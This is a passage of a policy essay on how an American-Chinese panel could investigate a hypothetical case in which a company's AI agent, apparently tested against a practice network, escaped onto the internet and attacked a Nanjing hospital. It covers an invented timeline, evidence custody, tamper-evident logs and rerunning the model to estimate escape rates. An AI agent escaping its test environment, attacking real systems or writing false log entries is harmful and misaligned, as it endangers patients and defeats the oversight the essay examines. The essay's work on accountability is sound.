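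### A joint investigation of the Nanjing case

*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, by Levite, Lu and colleagues, is a joint study by American and Chinese researchers from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Sharing evidence in a live case would be much harder, and the two governments would have to agree on the procedure in advance.

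The earlier Nanjing hospital example can serve as a test, starting from Washington's first notice at 08:00 on Tuesday. Suppose the two governments have already agreed on a panel of two Americans, two Chinese and three experts from other countries. A laboratory in Singapore holds the evidence.

To keep evidence under seal, each side gives the custodian encrypted copies of its records. The panel reads them in a room without phones or a network connection and may take out only written answers to agreed questions. Neither government receives the other's raw records.

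The custodian first checks whether the company's agent was the intruder. Washington's notice has already revealed the agent's addresses and file names, so a match on those would prove little. The custodian instead compares details that neither side has shown the other, such as the exact time and size of each connection. Exchanging digital fingerprints of these details directly would not keep them secret. A computer can, for example, fingerprint all of the about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type within minutes and look up the match. If the two sides did not trust a custodian, they could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common.

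The first three days might go as follows. All the details are invented.

| Hour | Beijing time | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tuesday 08:00 | Washington sends its notice | An American claim, still unchecked |
| 1 | 09:00 | Beijing acknowledges it, and both governments order the hospital, the company and its cloud provider to preserve records | Nothing yet |
| 4 | 12:00 | The hospital and the company deposit their records | Later edits will be detectable |
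| 6 | 14:00 | Washington names the company in its second notice | Whom to question |
| 10 | 18:00 | The custodian matches 188 of the hospital's 200 suspicious connections | The company's agent was there, but someone else may have been too |
| 18 | Wednesday 02:00 | The cloud provider traces the other 12 to a server that the agent had rented | Probably no second intruder |
| 24 | 08:00 | The panel publishes its first statement | The model, account and computers, but not whether anyone gave an order |
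| 30 | 14:00 | The panel reads the agent's instructions | Its written task was to attack a practice network for an imaginary hospital |
| 38 | 22:00 | The panel finds a software-download server that gave the agent a way onto the internet | An accident was technically possible |
| 46 | Thursday 06:00 | A Chinese member asks about an engineer who also works on a Pentagon contract | A reason for doubt |
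| 56 | 16:00 | The panel reads the engineer's messages to the agent and finds none after the test began | No recorded order from him during the attack |
| 72 | Friday 08:00 | The panel publishes an interim report | No recorded order from anyone, though an unrecorded one remains possible |

The statement at hour 24 would be the most useful for preventing retaliation, because it would come early enough to influence decisions and would stop officials in either capital from arguing about whose agent it was. The panel should resist pressure to say more at that point, because nobody would have read the agent's instructions yet.

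By hour 72 the panel should give a separate confidence level for each of the four questions. It might be nearly certain about the model but only moderately confident that there was no order, and a single grade would hide that difference. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* describes a workshop exercise in which participants considered how much confidence is enough in a politically sensitive case. The answer surely depends on what a government plans to do, since moderate confidence may be enough to postpone retaliation but not to close the case.

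Examining the sealed records should change Chinese opinion more than Washington's notice did. If an innocent American government would pass this examination 80% of the time and a guilty one 20% of the time, officials who still saw a 20% chance of American guilt after the notice would lower their estimate to about 6% after a pass. Those still at 69% would drop to 36%, so some would want the investigation to continue.

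In the second week, the panel could rebuild the test at the company's offices and run the preserved model 100 times. Nine escapes would make the company's account more believable. No escapes would weaken the account but not disprove it, because an accident with a 1% chance of happening in each run would fail to appear in 100 runs about 37% of the time. Repeating the test also cannot rule out that someone ordered the escape, because an agent that might have escaped by itself could still have had help.

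A technical report could follow after a month. Interviews would take longer, and the company's lawyers would want to attend even if prosecutors could not use what its staff said. The panel would also ask when American officials first learned that the company's tests were unsafe. If they had ignored a warning in the spring, the panel could use its final report, perhaps six months after the attack, to hold them responsible for carelessness without accusing them of ordering the attack.

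### Secrets, forgeries and political pressure

The American company would probably object to Chinese experts in its offices. Its model might be worth billions of dollars, and American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it. But the panel would rarely need direct access to the model. Company engineers could run it on a machine the panel had inspected while the experts watched what it did. Sharing the logs would be harder because they may reveal how the company trains its agents or what other customers do. The custodian could remove unrelated passages if one expert from each side checked the cuts. A government would also need to give the company legal permission in advance, or legal review could take up the first three days.

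Intelligence agencies have a better reason to refuse. If an American agency had intercepted a call in which a foreign official ordered an attack, sharing the recording would reveal to that official that his phone was not secure. Collins and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence agencies' practice of "tearlines", which separate what they can share from the more secret parts of a report. The panel could use the shared part as a lead, but it should not base a finding on it. Otherwise a government could supply an unsupported accusation and have the panel endorse it. This rule would leave some true accusations unproven, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

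Companies can make logs harder to forge by putting the fingerprint of each entry into the next one. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link in the chain. If the company also sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every minute, it cannot later rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. The chain does not stop an AI agent from writing false entries, so the recording software has to run where the agent cannot reach it.

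Comparing records from different owners is a stronger check, because a guilty government would struggle to make the hospital, a foreign cloud provider and several internet carriers all change their records to match. The check is weakest for the instructions, which may exist only in the developer's records.

A government could also exert political pressure without forging anything, by delaying visas, cutting the panel's budget or threatening a member's employer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's fate shows how easily one government can stop an inquiry that depends on it. The two countries could reduce the risk by paying several years' costs in advance and letting the custodian publish each report on a fixed date, finished or not. Members who disagreed could attach their own opinions, as RAND proposed. A determined government could still walk out, but it would have to do so publicly.

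### Models that anyone can run

The Nanjing investigation works because the company ran its own model and kept the records. If someone runs an openly released model on private machines, the developer will have no account, payment or log to show investigators. Investigators also can't reliably infer who used a model from where it was made, a problem already familiar from cyber attacks. According to Grindal and colleagues, hackers from Russia, North Korea and Iran reportedly used EternalBlue, an attack method that America's National Security Agency had reportedly developed.

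Investigators would have to work from the computers instead. If the agent ran on rented servers, the cloud company may know who paid, and the servers may still hold the agent's instructions, notes and messages. If the country hosting the servers acted quickly, police could seize them before the operator wiped them. A shared body could help most here by having contacts at cloud companies and an agreed form for emergency preservation requests.

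If a state ran an open model in its own data centre and sent the traffic through hacked machines abroad, the panel might never find the instructions given to the model. It should then say that it does not know who was responsible, though it could still report that the model was available to everyone and that the last visible server belonged to another victim.
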